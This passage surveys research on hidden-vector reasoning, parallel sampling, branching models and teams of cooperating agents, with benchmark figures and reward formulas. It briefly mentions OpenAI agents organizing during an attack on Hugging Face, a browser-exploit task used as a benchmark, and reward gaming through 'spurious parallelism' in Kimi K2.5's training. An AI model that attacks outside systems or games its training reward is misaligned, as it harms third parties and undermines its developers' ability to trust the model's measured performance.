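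Part of the reason is that the averages contained little to explore. Their mean uncertainty was about that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 96% and 4%. When the model was less certain, the alternatives were often prepositions or punctuation marks, such as two kinds of bracket, rather than different ways of solving the problem.

But even when the researchers gave another model, Pythia-1B, equally weighted averages of several random tokens, it had settled on very few possibilities by the last layers. A copy with random parameters didn't do this, and the effect grew gradually stronger across versions saved during training. Models apparently learn to settle on one possibility as they learn to predict the next token.

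In a second test, on Coconut itself, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues retrained GPT-2 and three newer models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, to solve ProsQA puzzles with hidden thoughts. They removed the thoughts and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two possible answers. GPT-2 stayed at 99.0%, and no model lost more than one percentage point. The final answer already dominated the first hidden thought, whereas in models that reasoned in writing, the next step dominated at first and the answer only at the end. The Coconut models had learned to find the answer in a single forward pass and carry it through the hidden thoughts, so their advantage over written reasoning on these puzzles came from neither superposition nor extra depth.

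Models trained from scratch behaved differently. On a simplified version of the puzzles, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with its hidden thoughts and 13.8% without them. Its thoughts favored the correct next step but also gave substantial probability to the other places one step away. This held even when the model had first learned to reason in writing, so that training alone doesn't explain why superposition disappears in larger models.

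Width mattered more than depth for these models, as the construction for graph search suggests. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, the one with 2 layers and vectors of 768 numbers scored 96%, while the one with 12 layers and vectors of 320 numbers scored 72%. No model with vectors of 64 numbers or fewer scored above 68.3%, however many layers it had.

The positive result is weaker than it may look. When a hidden thought gives some probability to two next steps, the model may be following both, or it may be unsure which is right. The drop in accuracy shows that the model needs its hidden thoughts, but that could be because they add serial depth. The negative results also have limits. The Coconut tests used small models on puzzles they could solve in one pass, so the models had little need to learn anything harder. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues didn't test looped transformers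 or models that learned hidden reasoning through rewards. They also suggest a more modest benefit of hidden thoughts, that a vector can express an intermediate result that is hard to put into words.

### Returning the last layer to the first

Passing more information between steps can help a model even without superposition. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits. If the last layer's vector has 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it takes up 64,000 bits, although it holds much less useful information than that.

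The full-bandwidth transformer that Wang and colleagues designed keeps this vector instead of discarding it. The model writes a token as usual, but its next input combines the token with the last layer's vector:

next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here h is the vector from the last layer, e is the vector for the token just written, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number in W_G e into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each part of the old vector is kept. The extra arithmetic is less than 1% of a forward pass.

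With feedback, the first layer can use a result from layer 30 at the next token, even if the model hasn't put that result into words. The model in the "river bank" example lacked this connection, so it couldn't use later words to revise the interpretation it had reached in its deeper layers. Feedback also means that reasoning no longer has to pass through readable text between tokens, so the unreadable part of the chain of reasoning can be much longer, although the calculation as a whole has no more steps than before.

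### Why feedback is hard to train in parallel

Teacher forcing supplies the tokens of a training text in advance, but not the last layer's vectors. The input at each position depends on the vector from the previous one, so exact training on the 8,192-token texts that Wang and colleagues used would take 8,192 sequential passes instead of one. The recurrent networks used before 2017 had the same problem. Coconut has a smaller version of it, because the model has to finish each hidden thought before starting the next.

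Wang and colleagues get around this with a few parallel passes over the whole text. The first is an ordinary forward pass. Before the second, the software moves every last-layer vector one position to the right and combines it with the token there. The second pass then runs on these combined inputs, and a third pass uses the vectors from the second in the same way. Using k passes trains the model to carry information through k − 1 steps of feedback.

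An answer may need thousands of such steps, so the model has to remain stable for far more steps than it was trained on. Models trained with only one or two passes broke down over longer stretches. Using three passes in just 3% of the training batches kept the model stable over 1,000 rounds of feedback. Nobody knows exactly why three are enough. One possible reason is that the tokens stay the same in every pass and only the added vectors change.

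Most of the training can remain ordinary. In the main schedule, 75% of the batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three, which costs

0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28

times as much computation as training without feedback. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters this way on up to 400 billion tokens. The table compares the largest of them with ordinary transformers of the same size, after further training to follow instructions. The math scores are for a single attempt. The programming scores are the chance that at least one of three attempts works.

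| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 68.4% | 70.1% | 67.9% | 71.0% | 71.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 46.4% | 47.4% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 48.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 47.2% | 47.6% |
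| MBPP (programming) | 40.3% | 41.9% | 40.5% | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Average | 50.0% | 52.4% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 52.4% |

Turning feedback on raises the average by about one point, mostly because of GSM8K. Letting the model read the prompt a second time, with the vectors from the first reading added, raises the average by another point, to the level of the ordinary model that trained on 2.5 times as much text. These are small differences on small tests. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points.

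Wang and colleagues estimate that the method helps about as much as training on 1.5 times as much text. Since it also takes 1.28 times as much computation to train, the gain for the same amount of computation is only about 17%. The method is more attractive if a company is running out of good text, or if the model will answer so many questions that the computation used in training hardly matters.

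When the models had not seen worked examples, feedback also often let them reach an answer in fewer tokens, presumably because the vectors carried intermediate results that an ordinary model has to write out. The effect weakened after the models learned from examples of ordinary written reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that copying those examples taught them to write everything out again.

Training with rewards, which produced the reasoning models, brings back the sequential problem. An older version of a model often writes the attempts, and the training program must calculate how likely the current version would be to write the same tokens. An ordinary transformer can compute all these probabilities in one parallel pass over the finished text, but with feedback, the current version first has to rebuild its vectors one token at a time. In tests on finished texts, three parallel passes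 gave a close approximation, but Wang and colleagues haven't yet trained a model with rewards in this way.

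## Several lines of reasoning at once within one model

Large models rarely learn to hold several candidate solutions in one vector, but they can easily write several chains of thought in parallel. The simplest way is to give a model the same question many times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and keep one of the answers.

### Independent attempts

Repeated attempts help most when a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, can recognize a right answer. In best-of-N sampling, the model makes N attempts and the checker picks the best one. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so at least one succeeds about 99.4% of the time.

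Without a checker, software can return the most common answer, a method called majority voting. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time. But voting reinforces whichever answer the model is more likely to give, so if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

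Real attempts fall far short of the 98% and 99.4% in these examples. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 167 programming problems. The model solved 62.2% of them in one attempt and 77.8% when hidden tests picked the best of eight. If each attempt had an independent 62.2% chance of solving any given problem, eight attempts would have solved 99.96%.

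The shortfall arises because all the attempts come from the same model, so they share its gaps in knowledge and its habitual mistakes. If one attempt fails, the problem is probably hard for that model, so the next attempt will probably fail too. In the extreme case, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest will score 50% however many attempts it makes.

The same thing limits voting. Suppose a model averages 60% accuracy because it has an 80% chance of answering correctly on two-thirds of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. With 101 votes per question, it gets nearly all of the easier questions right and nearly all of the harder ones wrong, so its score rises to about 67%, rather than the 98% it would reach with a 60% chance on every question.

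### Choosing among the attempts

A correct answer also doesn't help if the software discards it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive models each write three programs for each of 100 programming tasks, producing 500 sets of programs. When each model judged its own three programs and chose one, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct, compared with 419 when the models answered only once. Choosing the program that passed the most of the example tests supplied with the task gave 453 correct submissions from the same programs, at a lower cost.

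Most of this difference arose because the judging model often failed to return a usable choice, and the software then submitted nothing. Submitting the first available program in those cases added 61 correct answers. In math, where there were no example tests to run, voting and judging did about equally well, with 182 and 186 correct answers out of 292.

A cheap model that makes several attempts can cost more per problem and still score lower than another model that makes one. On 60 math problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7% with one attempt and 86.7% when it judged three attempts, at 17.6 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% with one attempt, at 10.3 cents per problem.

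### Parallel attempts or one longer chain

Researchers disagree about whether a model should spend a given number of tokens on several attempts or on one longer line of reasoning. In the experiments that Liu and colleagues cite to support the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, one long chain beat a vote among shorter ones. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five models on three sets of problems, and chains that built on earlier attempts also beat parallel voting, in 95.6% of the configurations.

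Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, found the opposite with a small model on competition math. Accuracy with a single chain soon stopped improving as they allowed more tokens, while voting among several chains did better with the same total number of tokens. They blame "tunnel vision", in which a poor start commits the model to a poor approach. To test this, they had the model continue from the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of failed attempts. The model reached the right answer less often as the flawed beginning got longer.

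Gu and colleagues looked for the cause in larger models. They compared parallel attempts with sequential ones, in which the model saw either its last solution or all its previous ones and had to answer again, for up to eight rounds. Parallel attempts did better in both math and programming. The researchers then tested three possible explanations:

- **Voting or selection.** Only the parallel method had a way to combine its answers. Giving the sequential method the same one didn't help in math, and in programming it narrowed the gap without closing it.
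- **Longer prompts.** Earlier solutions make the prompt longer, which might confuse the model. But adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated code hardly changed Gemini's score on a single attempt (63.2% instead of 62.2%) and left its best-of-eight score the same.
- **Too little exploration.** Models that saw their earlier solutions tended to repeat them. Gemini's parallel programs had an average similarity of 0.88 out of 1, and its sequential ones 0.96. One model gave the answer 147 twice in a row, using the same faulty shortcut, when the right answer was 735.

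The evidence for the third explanation is good, but the comparison gave both methods the same number of solutions rather than the same number of tokens. Models that could see several earlier solutions thought much less before answering again, so the sequential method also used less computation. In two of three models, the sequential method caught up with the parallel one when the researchers showed the model exactly which hidden tests its programs had failed. Users rarely have such feedback, but the result suggests that sequential attempts work much better when the model gets new information each round.

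Switching to a different model can also help a run find new answers. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, found that 53.8% of sequential runs got stuck within four rounds in a set of answers they rarely left. Alternating between two models freed many of them. The mixed runs solved 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than parallel sampling with the same number of attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. A user would still have to recognize the right answer.

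These results don't show whether parallel or sequential reasoning is better in general, partly because the researchers mean different things by "sequential". A model that reasons for longer before its first answer can use its intermediate results, while a model asked to redo a finished answer often copies it. For the same number of tokens, though, parallel attempts are clearly faster. Wen and colleagues found that 16 chains on one chip took less than twice as long as one chain of the same length, because the chip fetches the model's parameters once for all of them. In *Second Thought*, agents that reasoned while waiting for their tools succeeded more often than agents that added at least as much reasoning to the main chain, in all four settings that allowed the comparison.

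### How a model forks and joins its reasoning

Since separate attempts can't divide up a problem, several groups have trained models to split their reasoning partway through, work on the branches in parallel and then continue from all of them.

*Multiverse* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must count the fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, whose numerator and denominator multiply to 20!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 20. One step is to find how many times each prime number divides 20!. For this step, the model writes a marker that opens a parallel section, then states the goal and lists one subtask for each prime.

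The software counts the subtasks and starts a branch for each. All the branches can read the text before the fork from its stored keys and values, but a mask keeps them from reading one another. The branch for the prime 2 counts the multiples of 2, 4, 8 and 16 up to 20 and adds the counts, which gives 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18. Meanwhile, the branch for 3 gets 6 + 2 = 8, the one for 5 gets 4 and the one for 7 gets 2.

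When the slowest branch has finished, the software joins the stored keys and values of all the branches. The model can then attend to the text of every branch, and it continues with a conclusion that lists the results. If the four branches took 60, 40, 30 and 30 tokens, running them in parallel would take as long as generating 60 tokens, instead of the 160 needed to run them one after another.

A better idea can save more time than splitting the work into parallel branches. In a fraction in lowest terms, all copies of a prime must be in either the numerator or the denominator, so only the number of distinct primes matters. There are eight primes up to 20, which gives 2⁸ = 256 fractions. Half of them are below 1, so the answer is 128, found without using any results from the branches.

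### Training a model to branch

Ordinary text contains very few examples of branching, so models have to learn the format first. *Multiverse* used another model to reorganize 1,000 existing chains of thought into forks and joins. Over 98% of the source chains contained steps that didn't depend on one another. *Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead taught the format with easy school problems, because the model that wrote its examples produced usable ones for 83.7% of the easy problems but none of the hard ones.

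Rewards can then teach a model when to branch, but they are difficult to set. When Zheng and colleagues rewarded only right answers, one version of their model branched in 13.6% of its solutions. A reward focused on branching raised this to 80.3%, but the score on one math test fell from 69.7% to 59.4%. They settled on rewarding accuracy alone in eight of every ten training steps. In the other two, a right answer earned 1.2 points with branching and 1 point without it, and a wrong answer lost 1 point. The model then branched in 63% of its solutions and scored 67.5% on that test.

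The reward in *Parason* also takes speed into account:

R = −1 + 2C(1 − αt + β₁s + β₂r + b)

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer always earns −1. The variable t is the length of the longest path through the branches, s is the share of the text in subtask branches, and r is the share in trial branches, which try alternatives. The training program measures t, s and r in standard deviations from their averages. The last term, b, is a capped bonus for writing more of the text outside the longest path. If β₂ is 0.1 and the other terms are zero, a right answer with r one standard deviation above average earns 1.2 instead of 1.

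Trial branches matter because hard problems involve a lot of guessing. To make 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10, a solver has to try many combinations before finding 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, trials made up 65.5% of the reasoning steps that DeepSeek-V4 could have run in parallel.

### Gains in accuracy and speed

ParaThinker splits its reasoning only once, at the start, into several complete chains, and then writes a summary based on all of them. The table gives its results with eight chains.

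| Model | Parameters | Accuracy in math and science | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiverse | 32 billion | Within 1 point of a similar sequential model on each of four tests | 18.5% faster on average, and up to 2.1 times as fast |
| ParaThinker | 1.5 billion and 7 billion | 12.3 and 7.5 points above a single chain, and 4.3 and 2.0 above voting | 7.1% slower than a single chain |
| Parallel-R1 | 4 billion | 48.9% on average, compared with 45.1% after sequential training | Not measured |
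| Parason | 8 billion | Up to 84.7% on average, compared with 82.2% before training with rewards | 1.38 to 1.62 times as fast as sequential writing |

The speedup depends on how much of the reasoning is independent. Its upper limit is the total number of tokens the model writes divided by the number on the longest path, much like the W/D ratio for processors. For Multiverse this ratio was only 1.15 to 1.18, so most of its reasoning still ran in sequence.

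Parason has a higher ratio, about 1.7, but a model can also raise this number by writing more. Before training with rewards, its longest path averaged 14,100 tokens on three math tests, and its ratio was 1.27. With the strongest reward for trial branches, the ratio rose to 1.71, but the longest path also grew, to 15,700 tokens. The model wrote about 50% more text in total, and its accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.4%. The longest path became shorter than before training only in versions with a penalty for long paths (α = 0.1), and only in some settings, with a minimum of 13,200 tokens. Parason is much faster than writing the same branches in sequence, but a user may wait at least as long as before the training.

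The gains in Parallel-R1 may also come partly from better training rather than from parallel reasoning. Its best version let later branches read earlier ones, while the versions with isolated branches averaged about 47%. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues rewarded branching for the first 200 training steps and then rewarded only right answers. The model branched less and less, but its score on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising to a peak of 25.6%. The early branching apparently helped it discover approaches it could later use in a single chain.

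### When the branches become alike

Parallel branches add little if they all follow the same idea. In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) retrained Parallel-R1 and examined 1,156 of its forks, each with two branches. Another language model rated the two branches nearly identical in 62% of the forks.

The usual reward encourages this. It depends only on the final answer, and the same model writes both branches, so training strengthens whichever approach succeeds most often. In one example, the model had to count the complex numbers z for which z⁵ equals the conjugate of z. It made an algebra mistake before the fork, which both branches repeated, and both confirmed the wrong answer, 8 instead of 7.

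As a remedy, Qian and colleagues propose Diverse Parallel Thinking, which adds a reward if the branches begin with different tokens. A right answer earns 1 point, correctly formatted branching adds 0.2, and different first tokens add 0.1. Both bonuses apply in only two of every ten training steps. Because each token influences the ones after it, a different beginning can lead to a different approach. However, a model could also earn the reward by changing only the first word of each branch.

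The average score across several math measures rose from 49.3% to 51.3%, and the branches shared much less wording. The benefit over ordinary sequential training was smaller when the models could make many attempts. With 256 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, the sequential model solved 56.0%, Parallel-R1 50.9% and the new version 57.0%. The new version therefore mostly restored a variety of approaches that training in parallel thinking had reduced. Using four branches instead of two lowered single-answer accuracy on all three tests where the researchers tried it.

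### Commercial models

Zheng and colleagues note that Google credited parallel thinking with part of Gemini's success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. An advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Google also offers Deep Think to paying subscribers. In late 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 scored 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam in this mode, versus 37.5% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro.

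OpenAI's GPT-5 pro, released in August 2025, also uses parallel computation when it answers. OpenAI reported that outside experts preferred its answers to those of GPT-5's ordinary thinking mode 67.8% of the time, and that it made 22% fewer major errors. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, released the same summer, has several agents work on a question at once. These companies compared products that use different amounts of computation, so their figures don't show whether one longer chain of reasoning would have done as well with the same amount.

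## Teams of agents working at the same time

Agents in a team are more independent than branches within one model, which can all read everything the model wrote before the fork. Each agent has its own context (the text it can attend to) and its own tools, and may work for hours or days. It learns about the others' work only from the messages and files they write. A team can therefore handle far more material than fits into one context, but information can get lost between agents.

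### How a team divides a task

In many teams, a lead agent splits the task, gives each part to a helper and combines the results. Anthropic built its Claude Research product this way in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anthropic's prompts set the number of helpers and their roles, such as searching or checking citations. The system did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's own research test, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI expected developers to train models to coordinate instead of relying on such fixed instructions.

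A team can also work without a lead. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave identical agents the same task and a shared file system. Each agent claims a numbered folder and declares an approach that no other agent has claimed. It then posts its results, failures and scores for the others to read. It may adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and must then keep at least one variation of its own, so that the team doesn't settle on one idea too early.

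Claiming a job does not always stop another agent from doing it too. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that worked on the same software feature even though one had posted a note claiming it.

### How Kimi K2.5 learned to use helpers

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in early 2026, was trained to lead a team of agents. It can start up to 100 helpers, which make up to 1,500 tool calls between them, and it chooses each helper's task itself. Moonshot reports on its Kimi product site that some tasks run up to 4.5 times faster this way than with a single agent.

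During this training, only the lead learns. The helpers are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training program treats their answers as outside information, like search results. The Kimi Team explains in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that training all the agents together is unstable, partly because the final result doesn't show which agent deserves the credit. If nine helpers find the right facts and one makes a mistake, the final answer may be wrong, and penalizing the whole team would make the nine less likely to repeat what they did correctly.

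The lead's reward has three parts:

R = a × r_parallel + b × r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. With this term alone, training can end in "serial collapse", in which the lead does all the work itself. To prevent this, r_parallel rewards starting helpers. But the lead could collect this reward by starting dozens of helpers with pointless jobs, which the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the helpers complete. The weights a and b shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result counts.

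The training also limits time in a way that favors parallel work. It counts critical steps, which are the lead's own steps plus, for each group of helpers, the steps of the slowest one:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (lead's steps + slowest helper's steps)

Suppose the lead uses one step to start three helpers, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to write the answer. The team takes 54 steps in total, but only 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 of them are critical. Splitting the 30-step job evenly among three helpers would reduce the critical steps to 1 + 12 + 1 = 14, while adding a fourth helper with a new 10-step job would leave them at 32. The number of critical steps is the depth of the team's work, counted in an agent's actions instead of a chip's operations.

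The Kimi Team chose training tasks that one agent could hardly finish within the limit, such as searching many sources or reading very long documents, but never told the model to use helpers. On wide searches, a single agent needed 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as the trained team to reach the same score. Using a team also raised accuracy in finding items from 72.8% to 79.0%, on a measure that counts both missing and wrong items.

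Wide search is close to ideal for parallel work, because looking up one company's revenue doesn't depend on having found another's. Even so, a speedup of 4.5 times is far below 100 times. If all 100 helpers took part, Amdahl's law would give this speedup for a job that could run about 79% in parallel.

OpenAI has also begun to train models alongside other agents. Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, called it very difficult, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Earlier reasoning models were trained to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. The newer models cooperate readily, sometimes in ways that nobody planned. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organized themselves into teams during an attack on the company Hugging Face.

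### Where teams did better

The most systematic comparison is *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It used 12 tasks on which an agent can score its own work at any time, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips or turning a mathematical proof into computer-checkable form. The paper compared ten separate teams of ten agents with 100 agents working alone, counting only the best result from each setup. Every agent was a copy of the open model Qwen3.8-27B and worked for 12 hours. The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. The table shows five of the tasks.

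| Task | Average score of one agent | Average score of one team of ten | Best of ten teams, compared with best of 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalizing a proof (out of 100) | 3.5 | 23.2 | +188% |
| Classifying the points of a graph (out of 100) | 52.1 | 79.0 | +17% |
| Exploiting a browser flaw (out of 16) | 3.8 | 5.4 | +17% |
| Placing advertisements (out of 100) | 62.0 | 74.3 | +1% |
| Speeding up a text-decoding program (1/latency) | 0.72 | 1.33 | −8% |

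Teams scored higher than single agents on average at every task, but 100 separate agents have ten times as many chances of an unusually high score as 10 teams. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of 10 is about μ + 1.54σ on average, and the best of 100 is about μ + 2.51σ. In the graph task, agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula therefore predicts about 82 for the best agent (52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8) and about 92 for the best team (79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5). The best team's measured lead was slightly larger than this predicted gap of about 10 points. The formula correctly predicted whether the best team or the best agent would score higher on nine of the 12 tasks.

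The same reasoning explains why one big team does worse than several small ones. A team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it has to be much better on average to match the best of several attempts. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested this, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

Putting one agent in charge of assigning the work also made teams of ten perform worse. This is consistent with the results from Kimi K2.5, because Moonshot trained its model to lead, while Wang and colleagues used a fixed model. The tasks Wang and colleagues used also reward finding one very good solution, whereas a wide search consists of many small jobs that have to be assigned.

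Another test compares parallel work with longer serial work. A single agent averaged 52.0 on the graph task after 6 hours and only 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared notes for 6 hours used the same number of agent-hours as the 12-hour run and scored 5.4 points higher than one agent. But equal agent-hours may not mean equal token use, because agents in a team may read and write more in the same time. At equal dollar cost, teams running the small model beat five separate agents running the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks.

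Park and colleagues found larger gains in ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely solves these games, although newer models solve them easily. A team of five agents solved 8.0% of the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. It took 33 separate agents to match the team.

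Nearly all of this gain came from 4 of the 25 games. In one of them, LP85, none of 64 separate agents succeeded, but teams of five succeeded in 65% of their runs. Bad luck can hardly explain the difference. Zero successes in 64 tries are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5% per agent, which would give only about a 21% chance that at least one of five separate agents succeeds. However, each agent had a limited number of moves per level, so a team of five could learn from five times as many moves as one agent. The result doesn't show how one agent would do with that many moves.

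Teams of five agents wrote nearly twice as many tokens as five agents working separately. With little computation, the teams did worse because they put effort into coordinating before they had anything useful to share. Coordinating helped on long tasks. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked for 96 hours to write the smallest possible program that recognizes handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best agent working separately and 2,461 for the best human solution.

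Teams can also write better software. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, had agents rebuild 200 programs from scratch, given only each program's documentation and a copy they could run but not read. Teams with a lead and about four or five helpers scored higher than one agent but cost three to seven times as much. They were also slower, taking 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as a single agent when the lead waited for its helpers, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long when the lead kept working.

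Most of the benefit came from planning. When the helpers only explored how the original program behaved, and the lead then wrote and tested the code alone, the team scored as well as one that used helpers throughout, at half the cost. Cheap helpers were good enough for this exploration, providing 47.5% of the gain from expensive ones for 13.9% of the extra cost. But using cheap helpers to write the code made the result worse than a single strong agent's. Adding more helpers to write code also left the lead with more files to fit together, and the score stopped rising beyond four helpers.

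### Where one agent did as well

Samway and colleagues deliberately did not give the single agent the same budget as the teams. The single agent made about 20 tool calls per task, while the teams made between 44 and 140, so some of the teams' advantage may come from doing more work rather than from dividing it.

In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team consisting of a planner, an executor and a critic. Both used a model with 7 billion parameters to play ALFWorld, a text game about household jobs such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. A program improved the prompts for each, with the same limit on model calls. On 134 new tasks, the team succeeded in 76.9% and the single agent in 75.4%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent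 solved seven that the team failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The team did not outperform the single agent in this final test, even though it made 1.8 times as many calls per task. The search had left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. But this is weak evidence about parallel teams, because the three roles take turns and a small model playing all three may gain little from exchanging messages with itself.

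Many earlier experiments tested debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of debate and similar methods. The researchers in those studies often compared a group with a single answer from one model, which gives the group credit for its extra attempts. The groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines that also had several attempts or a similar budget.

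One of the nine studies shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a result. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a simple vote on the five answers the agents gave before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, about three points more than the debate, and used less computation.

Another study in the audit, by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela, gave single agents and groups the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several facts in sequence. Single agents did as well as groups or better at every budget large enough for a meaningful comparison. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A summary of a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text itself, so an agent that reads only another agent's summary can at best match one that reads everything.

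### Why the results disagree

The theorem assumes that an agent uses a long text as effectively as a short one, but real models don't. According to Anchan and Sen's *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), Tran and Kiela themselves found that groups of agents outperformed a single agent when the text it had to use was heavily corrupted. Anchan and Sen describe a trade-off between a single agent, which makes more mistakes as its context fills up, and a team, which loses information at each handover.

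They illustrate this with an agent that checks a list of financial transactions, where one mistake spoils the result. Suppose an agent with a fresh context gets about 1% of transactions wrong, its error rate climbs to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th, and each handover adds a 2% risk of failure. One agent then gets through 20 transactions without a mistake 57% of the time, while four agents that take five each succeed 71% of the time, despite three handovers. With 100 transactions, a single agent almost never succeeds, but a chain of 20 agents does 16% of the time.

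These error rates are invented, but Anchan and Sen also measured real rates for one model. Based on those rates, splitting the list was expected to help beyond about 10 transactions, and it did help in tests with 20, 50 and 100. The agents in this chain work one after another, so the gain comes from short contexts and not from parallel work. One agent that regularly summarized its progress and cleared its context could get the same benefit.

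Some tasks don't split well. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment in which teams did up to 70% worse than single agents on planning problems where each step depends on the last. In another they cite, GPT-5's score on a text-heavy task rose from 57.0 to 96.5 when it used an expert's way of dividing the task, while teams designed by software failed. The same number of agents can help or hurt, depending on how the task is divided.

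Teams also need a way to tell good results from bad ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 open models in groups of up to 30 agents. On the school math problems in GSM8K, one agent was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right 54.4% of the time, but voting achieved almost none of this possible gain. When the agents could read one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy rose by 26.5 points with one other agent in the group and by 26.6 with 29 others. Much of this improvement probably came from a second chance to think, because most of the models had to answer before explaining.

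In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, every agent could call a scorer, and a player of ARC-AGI-3 can see when it has cleared a level. An agent can then adopt another's discovery without trusting its judgment. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, gives little reliable feedback along the way. Park and colleagues found that a team of two did better on it than one attempt, but no better than two separate attempts.

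Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what researchers keep equal in their comparisons. Wang and colleagues matched the number of agents and the hours, Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens, and Samway and colleagues matched nothing. A user in a hurry may care most about hours, and matching hours favors teams because ten agents can write ten times as many tokens as one before a deadline. If the total number of tokens is fixed instead, a team has to make up for the tokens it uses on messages.

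### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026 a team of about 10,000 agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth. The agents proved that it doesn't, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

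According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents ran on an internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra and exchanged messages within groups. Some groups tried to prove that the motion stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about frictionless fluids. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The proof was ready about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into computer-checkable form.

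People steered the search at several points. OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group received. They used the company's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from all the groups, and passed these on, including to the winning group. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

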